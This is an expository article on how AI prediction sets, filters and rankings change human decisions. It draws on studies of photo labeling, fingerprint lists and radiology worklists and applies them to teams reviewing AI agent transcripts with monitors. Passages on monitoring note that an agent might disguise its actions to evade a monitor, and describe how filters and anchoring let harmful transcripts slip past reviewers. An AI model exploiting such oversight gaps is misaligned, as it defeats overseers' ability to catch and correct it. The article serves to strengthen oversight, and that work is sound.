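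A ranking also leaves some items with no chance of being seen if nobody reads to the bottom, as Ovaisi and colleagues note. A filter can give every item some chance by letting a few removed items through at random, much as teams reviewing documents for lawsuits audit the ones they left unread. Correcting the bias depends on whether each item's chance is above zero and whether the team knows what it is.

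Items that a recommender rarely shows can still be valuable. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, changed the recommendations on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off work shifts, to favor jobs with unfilled places over popular jobs with few openings. Fewer jobs received almost no recommendations, and more workers found shifts. The trial compared one prefecture with one neighbor for a month, so local events may account for some of the difference.

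### What randomization costs

Shuffling a whole list gives users worse results because it puts poor items at the top. Demsyn-Jones argues that it may also distort the measurement, since people who notice a senseless order may stop trusting the ranking and read more evenly. The experiment would then underestimate how much they normally rely on position. Students in the eye-tracking experiments did spend longer on reversed pages. Swapping neighboring items is much harder to notice.

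The swaps also did little measurable harm. In the half of Thumbtack's traffic that was subject to swaps, the share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower than in the other half, and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Thumbtack then used the results to correct its records of how often people contacted each professional, and the next successful ranking raised contacts by 1.6% and matches by 1.7%. A later version with inverse propensity weighting added another 0.7% and 0.9%, though the evidence for those gains was weaker. Both rankings included other changes, so the corrections may not account for all of the gains.

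How much a review team loses by adding randomness depends on where it adds it. If the team shuffles the 200 transcripts it plans to read, it loses nothing as long as it reads them all. If it gives some of those 200 places to randomly chosen transcripts from below the cutoff, it has to drop the ones just above the cutoff. If each of those has a 2% chance of being bad, dropping ten means missing an average of 0.2 bad transcripts.

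If ten of the 9,800 unread transcripts in a batch are bad, ten random picks have only about a 1% chance of including one. A marketplace can learn from such rare events because it has millions of visits, but a review team would have to pool its random picks over many batches to learn much.

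## What people gain and lose when an AI removes options

When a filter removes an item, nobody can learn from people's responses to it, but the removal may help the person choosing. Wrong answers distract from the right one, so ruling most of them out makes the choice easier. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems have studied this with systems that require a person to choose from a prediction set, which is a short list of possible answers.

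Most decision-support software suggests a single answer and leaves the person free to reject it. This works well only if people can tell when the suggestion is wrong, and often they can't. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed a system that removes some of the possible answers and has the person choose from the rest, so they never have to judge whether to trust the AI. The first tests used simulated people, but the same research group has since run large experiments with real people.

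### How conformal prediction builds the list

Conformal prediction turns an AI's scores into prediction sets that leave out the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the task is to say which of 16 things a distorted photo shows, and a team has 120 photos with known answers, called the calibration set.

1. Run the AI on the calibration photos. It gives each of the 16 labels a score between 0 and 1.
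2. For each photo, subtract the right label's score from 1 to get the conformal score. If the AI gave "dog" 0.9 for a photo of a dog, the conformal score is 0.1. If it gave "dog" only 0.2, the conformal score is 0.8. A high number means the AI did badly.
3. Choose an error rate α, the share of cases in which losing the right answer is acceptable. Sort the *m* conformal scores from lowest to highest and take the one in place ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 120 photos and an α of 10%, this is 121 × 0.9 = 108.9, which rounds up to the 109th. Call its value *q*. It is the quantile that sets the cutoff.
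4. For a new photo, keep every label that the AI scores at 1 − *q* or higher. If *q* is 0.85, the cutoff is 0.15. A photo with scores of 0.55 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat", 0.16 for "bear" and almost nothing for the rest gets a set of those three labels.

The guarantee depends on the new photo coming from the same source as the calibration photos. Its conformal score is then equally likely to take any of the 121 places in the combined order. The set keeps the right label if that place is one of the first 109, which has a probability of 109/121, or just over 90%.

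This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With any one set of 120 photos, the true rate will typically differ from it by two or three percentage points, and a larger set would narrow the gap. The guarantee is also an average over new photos, so a system could keep the right label for nearly every clear photo and lose it for far more than 10% of the difficult ones.

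A lower cutoff keeps the right answer more often but leaves more wrong answers next to it. If people have to choose from the set, their accuracy is the product of two probabilities:

P(correct) = P(right answer kept) × P(person picks it, if kept)

Suppose people are right 76% of the time when they choose from all 16 labels. If a cutoff keeps the right label in 95% of cases and people pick it in 90% of those cases, their accuracy rises to 85.5%. If a higher cutoff keeps the right label in only 80% of cases, accuracy can't exceed 80%, however well people choose.

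### Letting people answer "Other"

An obvious improvement would be to let people choose an answer outside the set when they think the right one is missing. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The participants made 194,407 judgments about 1,200 distorted photos, each showing one of 16 things, such as a chair, a truck or a bear. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI was right 84.8% of the time.

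The researchers used 120 of the photos for calibration and worked out every prediction set that any cutoff could produce for each photo. Their questionnaires covered all 19,200 combinations of photo and set, so they could compare all the cutoffs using the same answers. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but let them pick a label outside the set through an "Other" option.

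People did better with the strict version at every cutoff that might realistically be used. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so it gives no exact figure for the advantage. The difference disappeared when α was very high, because often no label passed the cutoff, and both versions then let people choose from all 16 labels.

This is because people used "Other" badly more often than they used it well. When the set lacked the right label, leaving it sometimes led to a correct answer, but there were consistently more cases in which people left a set that contained the right label and got the answer wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), a follow-up study, cites this comparison when introducing its own strict system.

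Letting people choose "Other" can lead to more mistakes even if they are fairly good at spotting bad sets, because most sets contain the right label. If a cutoff keeps the right label for 950 of 1,000 photos, "Other" can help only with the remaining 50. If people use it to get 40% of those right, they gain 20 right answers. If they also wrongly choose "Other" for 3% of the 950 good sets, they make about 28 mistakes. To come out ahead, they would have to reject fewer than about 2% of the good sets. If the cutoff kept the right label only 80% of the time, they could wrongly reject up to 10% of the good sets and still break even.

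This arithmetic somewhat overstates the loss, because some people who went outside a set containing the correct label would have picked a wrong label if they had stayed within it. The accuracy curves avoid this problem because they compare final results.

The experiment did not directly test filtering against ranking, because even the lenient version hid most of the labels until people chose "Other." *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that the study only compared people who had to choose from a set with people who didn't. A fuller test would include a group that saw all 16 labels in order of the AI's scores. The description of the questionnaires doesn't specify how the options in a set were ordered. If the AI's top-scoring label came first, position bias may have contributed to people's accuracy, though it would probably have affected both versions.

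### Finding the best cutoff

The best cutoff depends on how people behave, so a team has to learn it from people's answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed this up with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, a person who picks the right answer from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and a person who misses it in a small set would also have missed it in a larger one.

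Under this assumption, one judgment also shows what the same person would have done at many other cutoffs. With 120 calibration photos, there are 120 cutoffs to compare. A search that starts in the middle and rules out about half the remaining cutoffs with each judgment needs around seven judgments to cover them all, instead of 120.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can't judge the same photo for the first time twice. But the researchers confirmed a weaker version, that people are on average more accurate with smaller sets that contain the right label. This was clearest for the hardest photos, and it held for both the more accurate and the less accurate half of the participants. When the researchers scrambled the results for every photo to break the assumption, the search still found a cutoff where accuracy was only 3.8% lower than at the best one.

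### The wildfire game

In many jobs, unlike photo labeling, each decision affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried the same idea in a game where this happens. The 1,600 players each played ten rounds of fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. They tried to save as many tiles as possible by putting out one burning tile per turn. The fire then spread at random to neighboring tiles, more easily where there were more trees, and any tile left burning went out by itself after three turns.

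An AI agent that had trained on 150,000 simulated games scored each burning tile by how well the game was likely to go if the player put that tile out. The system then built an "action set", the list of tiles the player was allowed to choose:

1. Rescale the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0.
2. Add a small random boost to the score of every tile except the best one.
3. Keep the best tile, along with every other tile whose boosted score is within ε of the best.

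Suppose ε is 0.1 and four tiles have scores of 1, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.40. The player can usually choose only the first two. A random boost of 0.02 would add the third tile, but boosts that large occur only about one time in twenty. The randomness makes the sets change smoothly as ε changes, which helps an algorithm find the best ε with fewer games.

The parameter ε controls how much freedom the player has. At 0, the player can almost always choose only the tile the AI ranks highest, and at 1 the player can choose any burning tile. Players did best with ε at about 0.08 to 0.12, which leaves little freedom. Their average reward in that range was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone. This is called complementarity, when a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

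However, most of the gain came from the AI. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost. For every 100 tiles that people lost on their own, people using the system lost about 70 and the AI alone would have lost about 72, so the AI alone would have delivered about 94% of the improvement. People still added a small improvement, but the 2.31% figure may be slightly too high because the researchers identified the best range of ε from the same games.

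It is also unclear how much of that 2.31% reflects good judgment. One way to test this would be to compare people with a player who picks at random from the same action sets. If the random player did as well, the benefit would come from varying the AI's choices, not from human insight. The researchers describe the game as a toy task and call for tests on real decisions.

### Right alone, wrong with help

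A higher average can hide individual losses. Someone who would have labeled a photo correctly will get it wrong if the system has removed the right label and there is no way to leave the set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. For a single case, they define it as

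harm = max(0, [right alone] − [right with the system])

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The harm is 1 if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all cases is the system's harm rate.

Measuring this seems to require seeing the same person judge the same case both with and without help. Counterfactual monotonicity gets around the problem, because working alone is the same as choosing from the full set of labels. There are three possibilities:

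1. The person is wrong alone. The system can't make the result worse, so the harm is 0.
2. The person is right alone, but the set lacks the right answer. They have to choose a wrong one, so the harm is 1.
3. The person is right alone, and the set contains the right answer. They found it in the full set, so by the assumption they would also find it in the smaller one. The harm is 0.

Only the second case counts, so the harm rate is the share of cases in which the person was right alone and the AI removed the right answer:

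harm rate = P(right alone and right answer removed)

The following invented example uses the earlier 1,000 photos and a strict set.

| | Right answer kept | Right answer removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 740 | 20 | 760 |
| Person wrong alone | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The harm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If people get 855 photos right with the system, those are the 740 they would have got right anyway and 115 of the 210 they would have got wrong. The system therefore prevents 115 errors and causes 20, for a net gain of 95 correct answers. Someone who sees only the rise in accuracy from 76% to 85.5% would not know that the system caused any errors.

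A team can use the formula before deploying the system. The only inputs are a record of people's unaided judgments, the right answers, and the sets of options the AI would have shown.

The formula counts the harm done by removing answers but assumes that no harm is done by influencing people. If a person who sees only "dog" and "wolf" starts to doubt a correct answer of "dog", the true harm is higher than the formula gives. The same is true if the options appear in ranked order and the person leans toward the AI's first choice.

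The weaker assumption, that people do better with smaller sets on average, gives only a range for the harm rate. The formula gives the lower limit. The upper limit adds every case in which the person was wrong when working alone and the set kept the right answer, which in the example gives 20 + 210 = 230, or 23%. In the researchers' data, the upper limit was also about 23% at every cutoff for the AI used in the strict-versus-lenient experiment. A range from a few percent to 23% is too wide to be reassuring.

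### More accuracy, more harm

To see how harm and accuracy vary together, the researchers used a dataset of 32,431 unaided judgments by 145 people on photos with four levels of distortion. They left out the judgments on the most distorted photos, which people labeled poorly, and tested five AI classifiers on the other three levels. They used a statistical model of human choices to estimate how well people would do with each set. They then repeated the analysis with the judgments people had made using sets in the earlier experiment and found the same pattern.

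Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. Larger sets caused less harm because they excluded the right answer less often. On the most distorted photos the researchers kept, the most accurate cutoffs had harm rates above 1%, so keeping harm below 1% would have required a less accurate cutoff. The clearer photos involved hardly any trade-off between accuracy and harm.

The researchers also offer a way to choose a cutoff that keeps average harm below a set limit. They count the harmful cases in a calibration set of *n* judgments, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. They then lower the cutoff until the result is within the limit. With 120 judgments, a 5% limit allows five harmful cases, because 6/121 is just under 5%. A 1% limit allows none, because even one harmful case would give 2/121, or about 1.7%. Small calibration sets therefore lead to cautious cutoffs.

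This limit treats all errors as equally bad, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts as much as mistaking a knife for a bottle. In medicine or oversight, a team would want to give more weight to the errors with the worst consequences, which the researchers leave for later work. A low average could also hide a much higher harm rate for one group of patients or one type of incident.

### From labeling photos to overseeing an AI

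These experiments make a strong case for restricting people's choices on one kind of task. The participants were paid volunteers without special training, and the AI was better than they were, so a person who disagreed with it was usually wrong. A specialist who knows when to choose an answer outside the set might do better with an "Other" option. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez mention a Google tool that gives doctors and nurses a short list of possible diagnoses for skin conditions, and cite a study in which it improved about one diagnosis in every eight to ten. This suggests that short lists can help professionals too, but it doesn't show that professionals should be prevented from choosing something else.

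The researchers also had a known right answer for every photo, which they needed to calibrate the sets, find the best cutoff and measure harm. An oversight team often lacks such answers, particularly for new kinds of misbehavior. If the team uses reviewers' verdicts as the right answers, any faults that reviewers regularly overlook will be missing from the calibration data, and the guarantee will not cover them.

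The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Unlike the photos given to an image classifier, an AI agent might disguise its actions to get past a monitor. Even without deception, a new model may fail in ways its predecessors did not. In either case, a 95% rate measured on last year's transcripts could be much too high. Even if the rate is accurate, the 5% of cases where the filter removes the right answer could be the most important ones.

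When faults are rare, a filter can also meet its guarantee while missing every fault. In a monitoring queue, each transcript has two possible labels, "harmful" and "harmless". Filtering out a transcript amounts to giving it a prediction set that contains only "harmless". If 50 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a filter that removes all 10,000 has kept the right label for 99.5% of them, which easily meets a 95% guarantee.

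A team can fix this by calibrating only on harmful transcripts. With 120 known examples and an error rate of 10%, it would set the cutoff so that at least 109 of them pass. The guarantee then applies to recall, and about 90% of harmful transcripts of the same kinds should reach a reviewer. But that cutoff might let through 900 transcripts when the team has time to review 200, so the team would have to find more reviewers or accept a lower recall.

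When a team can't read every transcript, a filter's counterfactual harm also depends on what the team would have read without it. Suppose the filter passes 200 transcripts, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. Without it, the team might read 200 at random and find one harmful transcript on average. That random sample would include an average of 0.2 of the ten harmful transcripts the filter removed, so the filter does almost no harm compared with reading at random. Compared with a ranking, the harm depends on whether the team would have read past item 200 and found some of those ten.

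The strict design has another drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. When people can answer "Other", the team can take a sudden rise in its use as a warning that the AI may be dropping right answers. A strict set removes this warning along with the mistakes. And when the set contains a single label, the person can only confirm the AI's answer. A team could keep the strict rule for the recorded verdict but let reviewers note when they think the right answer is missing, so that their objections are visible without affecting accuracy.

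A team can also measure the harm on its own cases by giving reviewers every option in a random sample of those cases. This provides the unaided judgments the formula requires, provided that the team later learns the right answers. The sample would need to be fairly large, because at a harm rate of 2%, 100 cases would contain only about two examples of harm.

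## When a visible ranking pulls the reviewer toward the AI's errors

The formula for counterfactual harm includes the right answers an AI removes, but not the effect of the AI's ordering on a person's choice among the rest. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models both mathematically. In the model, an algorithm ranks *n* items, one of which is the best, and passes its top *k* to a person. The person picks whichever of those *k* items is highest in their own ranking. If *k* is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if *k* is *n*, the person sees everything.

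### Two imperfect rankings

Both parties make mistakes, which follow a standard formula called the Mallows model:

P(ranking) = e^(−φ*d*) / *Z*

Here *d* is the number of pairs of items that the ranking puts in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy of whoever made it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three items, A, B and C from best to worst, and an accuracy of 1, the probabilities are:

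| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 48.6% |
| A C B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B A C | 1 | 17.9% |
| B C A | 2 | 6.6% |
| C A B | 2 | 6.6% |
| C B A | 3 | 2.4% |

Two of these rankings put A first, so either party alone picks the best item 66.5% of the time.

The result of combining the person's ranking with the AI's depends on how the person formed theirs. In the unanchored case, the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, as they would be if the person had ranked the items before seeing the AI's list. In the fully anchored case, the person takes the AI's order as the truth, so their ranking is the AI's order with random errors of their own added.

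### An unordered pair beats either party alone

The first theorem covers a person and an AI who are equally accurate, with no anchoring. If the AI forwards exactly two items to the person, the two together pick the best item more often than either would alone.

In the example, the AI passes A and B to the person 66.5% of the time and A and C 24.5% of the time. It drops A in the other 9%. The person prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and A to C 84.4% of the time. Together they pick A in 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 69.3% of cases. The person corrects the AI in 18.6% of cases and wrongly overrules it in 15.9%, for a net gain of 2.7 percentage points.

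The proof pairs each case in which the person corrects the AI with one in which the person spoils a right answer. Swapping A and the AI's first-ranked item in both parties' rankings turns any correction into a spoiled answer, and each spoiled answer comes from exactly one correction. The two kinds of case are therefore equal in number and can differ only in probability.

With two items on the list, the AI must have ranked A second in any correction. The swap moves A up one place in the AI's ranking, which fixes one wrong pair and makes that ranking e^φ times as likely. But it moves A down in the person's ranking, which adds at least one wrong pair and makes that ranking at least e^φ times less likely. Since both parties have the same φ, a spoiled answer is never more likely than the matching correction, and is sometimes much less likely. For example, if the AI ranks the items C A B and the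 person ranks them A B C, the swap gives A C B and C B A. The AI's ranking then has one fewer wrong pair and the person's has three more, so with φ = 1 the correction is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the spoiled answer.

### An ordered list can be worse than the AI alone

The second theorem shows that with full anchoring, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone for any *k* below *n*, however accurate either is.

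In the example, the AI ranks A first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time. A fully anchored person keeps the AI's order of the top two 73.1% of the time and reverses it 26.9% of the time, so they pick A in 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 55.2% of cases. The person now corrects the AI in only 6.6% of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 17.9%.

The proof uses the same swap. The person's ranking scatters around the AI's, so swapping two items in both lists only changes their names, and the person's ranking is as likely as before, given the AI's. The AI's ranking becomes more likely because A has moved to the top. Every spoiled answer is therefore more likely than the matching correction.

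A full ranking is even worse in the example. The person picks the AI's first, second and third items with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and A occupies those places with the same probabilities. The probability that the person picks A is therefore the sum of the squares of the unrounded values, which is 51.1%.

Full anchoring is an extreme assumption. The person contributes no knowledge but still makes random mistakes, whereas someone who simply copied the AI's first choice would be right 66.5% of the time. To cover milder cases, Donahue and colleagues replace *d* in the person's formula with a weighted average. A weight of *w* goes to the ranking's distance from the AI's order, and 1 − *w* to its distance from the true order. Applied to the three items, this gives:

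| Weight on the AI's order | Ordered pair | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 51.1% |

The pair loses its advantage over the AI alone once the weight passes about 0.22. A shuffled filter both removes items and hides their order, and the table shows the effect of each change separately. Starting from a full ranking with a weight of 0.5, removing the last item raises accuracy by 3.8 points. Hiding the order instead raises it by 7.9 points, if this removes the anchoring completely. At a weight of 0.25, the two gains are nearly equal. So when people anchor strongly, hiding the order alone provides much of the benefit of a shuffled filter.

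Donahue and colleagues also simulated choices among five items. The person and the AI together did better than either alone when anchoring was weak or the list was short. When anchoring was strong enough, it was best to show only one item, which left the decision to the AI. Results were similar in a second model, in which each party sees every item's true value plus random noise. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that without anchoring, every list length from two to four helped in that second model, while under full anchoring each added item lowered accuracy.

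The benefit of an unordered list also depends on how accurate the person and the AI are relative to each other. If the person's accuracy in the three-item example is 1.3 and the AI's is 1, an unordered pair raises the success rate only from 74.2% for the person alone to 74.3%. If the AI is the more accurate one, the pair gets 71.4%, which is worse than the AI alone. Improving the AI helps less than improving the person because A is usually on the list already, and the person still has to choose it. The model also fixes the length of the list, whereas a conformal prediction set can shrink to one item when the AI is confident.

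### An AI that makes different mistakes

In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025), Donahue and three other researchers later dropped the assumption that the person and the AI want the same thing. In their example, Alice is choosing among three driving routes. She recognizes the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. If a map application shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. An application that shared her preferences would show her the top two, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time.

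The researchers prove that this works in general when only one item has value to the person. The most helpful AI puts that item first and the rest in reverse order, so that the items the person is most likely to confuse with the best one tend to drop off the list. In the three-item example, an AI that aims for the order A C B instead of A B C raises the accuracy of an unordered pair from 69.3% to 74.0%, while its own accuracy stays at 66.5%. They also extend the earlier result beyond pairs. If the two parties are equally accurate and agree on every item the person values, any list longer than one item and shorter than the full set improves on the person alone.

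The benefit disappears if the AI and the person disagree about the best item. Disagreement about other items also does harm if they are nearly as good as the best one, or if the person is very error-prone and the items aren't among the least valuable. The model assumes that the person sees an unordered set and isn't influenced by position, which Song and colleagues say is almost certainly false in practice. The person also loses some ownership of the decision. Someone choosing between one good option and one obviously bad one will usually be right, but the AI has made most of the decision by choosing the alternative. And if the AI's first choice is wrong, the close competitor that might have replaced it is probably not among the options.

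### How far real overseers move

Both models concern choosing one item from several, so the theorems don't establish how many verdicts will be wrong when a reviewer judges each transcript separately. The underlying concern still applies, because a second opinion is useful only if its errors differ from the first's.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people checking an AI's answers to questions they knew little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people recruited online gave their own answer and a probability for it, questioned the AI, and then answered again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

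People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. The probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Much of that increase was reasonable, since someone who knew only the AI's accuracy should have put 75% on its answer. The odds they gave to the AI's answer also rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, but only 2.2 when it was wrong. But because they still moved toward wrong answers, the check added errors of its own, as in the anchored model.

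In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a first estimate, read the AI's answer and reasoning, gave another estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, again no better than the AI's 75%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

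Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Alternatively, the questions the AI got wrong may have had misleading sources online. Only ten people worked without the AI, which is too few to settle this. The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones. A more capable system would probably give fewer wrong answers but defend them more convincingly.

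Anchoring can also occur without changing overall accuracy. In an experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and others had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two cases apart from how much evidence they demand before answering yes. If *H* is the share of real themes people accept, *F* is the share of absent themes they accept, and *z* converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve, then:

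- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For example, someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of absent ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a threshold of 0.64. If those shares rise to 60% and 15%, sensitivity barely changes, but the threshold falls to 0.39. The person is about as good at telling real themes from absent ones, but misses fewer real themes and accepts more absent ones.

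People without AI help had a high threshold of 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The groups didn't differ significantly in sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the puzzles were better at them, but their thresholds were no different. A lower threshold isn't always worse, since people who demand a lot of evidence miss many real themes. The concern for oversight is that the AI changes the reviewers' standard without anyone deciding to.

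### Does opening every item help?

Professional fingerprint examiners have been tested on the kind of ranked list they use at work. When police search a database for a print from a crime scene, the software returns a list of candidates with the most similar first. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) slipped altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to give a verdict on every one, so they couldn't skip the low-ranked candidates the way people do with search results.

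In the first of three experiments, with 55,200 comparisons, the position of the true match had no significant overall effect on how often examiners missed it. They missed it 26% of the time when it was at the top of the list, 31% when it was low on the list and 26% when it was at the very bottom. Position mattered more when they worked quickly. They spent longest on the true match when it was at the top.

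False identifications were rare but clustered in the first few places on the list. Of the 49 in the experiment, 37 may have been clerical slips, because the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list. The other 12 also occurred mostly near the top. This is weak evidence of anchoring, since the software ranks the most similar prints highest, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred when the true match was lower on the same list. These cases are suggestive but very few. The 20-candidate lists had four, and none remained after the researchers excluded possible slips.

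Requiring a verdict on every item therefore seems to remove much of the effect of position, provided that people take their time.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, and they still moved toward its mistakes. No group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't rule out that judging first helped somewhat. But it doesn't keep a person's final verdict independent if they can revise their first judgment. In the unanchored model, by contrast, the person chooses according to the ranking they already had.

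Half the people in the first study read AI-written arguments for each answer before questioning the AI. They moved less toward the AI's answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

The chance of a £6 bonus had no significant effect in the first study. In the second, later participants could earn $15 for each right answer, and doing research still made them more confident in the AI's mistakes. Half the freelancers also received AI-written questions to guide their research, but these did not help, and experts judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful.

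**Withholding the recommendation.** One of Benk and Miller's groups could use the AI to explore the evidence and alternative interpretations, but got no recommendation. Their threshold was 0.09 below that of people without AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is promising, but it doesn't prove that the shift disappeared, because 0.09 is about half the shift from a plain recommendation and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. This group was also slower, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who got a plain recommendation.

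**Hiding the AI's findings.** *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers checking AI-generated video advertisements with the help of AI judges that point out possible errors. Two reviewers checked 60 of the advertisements with the findings hidden, and on average they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes. When reviewers could see the findings, the majority marked it as wrong in 58%. They accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, although only 46% of those findings were correct according to labels made with the findings hidden. Some of the difference may be real errors that people missed without help, in which case the 46% understates the judge's precision. But the reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about pronunciation, perhaps because they could check those by ear.

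**Changing scores and shuffling.** In their other two experiments, Dror and Wertheim altered the similarity scores next to the fingerprints and reordered some lists at random. Widening or narrowing the range of scores had no overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. Reordering led to more missed matches in one and made no difference in the other. Neither experiment directly tested the remedy, because the scores remained visible and the examiners had no reason to think that the order was random, so they may have kept relying on it. Telling examiners that the list is shuffled and hiding the scores could work better, as it did for the students who ranked shuffled search results.

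Of these remedies, hiding the AI's assessment until the reviewer has reached a verdict has the best support, though no experiment has tested it on agent transcripts. A team that shuffles its 200 transcripts and hides the scores could also lock each verdict before revealing the monitor's assessment. A second reviewer could then settle any disagreements, so that the first isn't tempted to defer to the monitor.

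This might reduce the number of transcripts the team can read. If the difference in speed between Benk and Miller's two groups carried over, a team that could read 200 transcripts with recommendations would read only about 120 without them. Some of the extra time probably came from exploring the evidence, so the actual slowdown could be smaller. Hiding the monitor's output for only a random part of each batch would take less time. If reviewers flag many more transcripts when they can see the output, the team learns how much it affects their verdicts and can have someone recheck the extra flags without it.

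## Medical triage: reading urgent scans first versus leaving scans unread

Hiding an AI's score until the reviewer decides helps only with the items that someone opens. Radiology departments have more scans than their staff can read promptly, and they have tried several ways of using AI to decide which ones get attention. Their results are especially useful because a missed cancer is often discovered later, regardless of what the AI or the radiologist concluded.

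Hospitals use AI scores in three ways. Reordering is a form of ranking that moves suspicious scans up the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a report, but a person still reads them all. In reduced reading, a person also reads every scan, but low-scoring scans get less human attention because they get one reader in programs where two is standard. Rule-out is a form of filtering in which low-scoring scans are reported as normal without anyone reading them.

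### Reordering the worklist

A chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer, and a CT scan usually follows if the X-ray looks suspicious. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested using AI to reorder 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI flagged suspicious X-rays for immediate reporting, and on the other days it didn't. Readers could see the AI's findings every day, so only the order differed.

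Reordering cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference easily explained by chance. Cancer stage and time to treatment didn't differ significantly either. Saving 13 hours made little difference to patients who then waited weeks for the next appointment. In an earlier, smaller study, members of the same team cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 by having staff report X-rays immediately and send patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day.

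A program in San Francisco also combined early reading with early appointments. UCSF's *AI helps accelerate breast cancer diagnosis for high-risk women* (2026) reports that an AI identified 525 high-risk women from about 4,100 mammograms. These women could have their scans read immediately and any further imaging done the same day. Among those who had cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from more than two months to under ten days. Because the AI and the faster appointments were introduced together, the result can't show how much each contributed. The English trial suggests that reordering scans alone does little when the delay is at another step. Similarly, a monitor that ranks a dangerous transcript first won't help much if the person who can shut the agent down checks reports once a week.

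### Who waits longer

Reordering doesn't create any reading time, so every minute it saves for one scan is a minute another scan has to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait in a queue with one server and random arrivals:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*

Here *m* is the average time an item takes, ρ is the share of time the reader is busy, and *c*² measures how much reading times vary. Suppose a radiologist takes six minutes per scan on average, nine scans arrive per hour, and *c*² is 1. The radiologist is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 minutes.

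Now suppose an AI flags 20% of the scans and the radiologist always takes flagged ones first. Reading them takes up a share *h* = 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the radiologist's time. If flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, queueing theory gives these waits, where *W* is the original 54 minutes:

- flagged scans: *W* × (1 − ρ)/(1 − *h*) = 54 × 0.1/0.82 = 6.6 minutes
- unflagged scans: *W*/(1 − *h*) = 54/0.82 = 65.9 minutes

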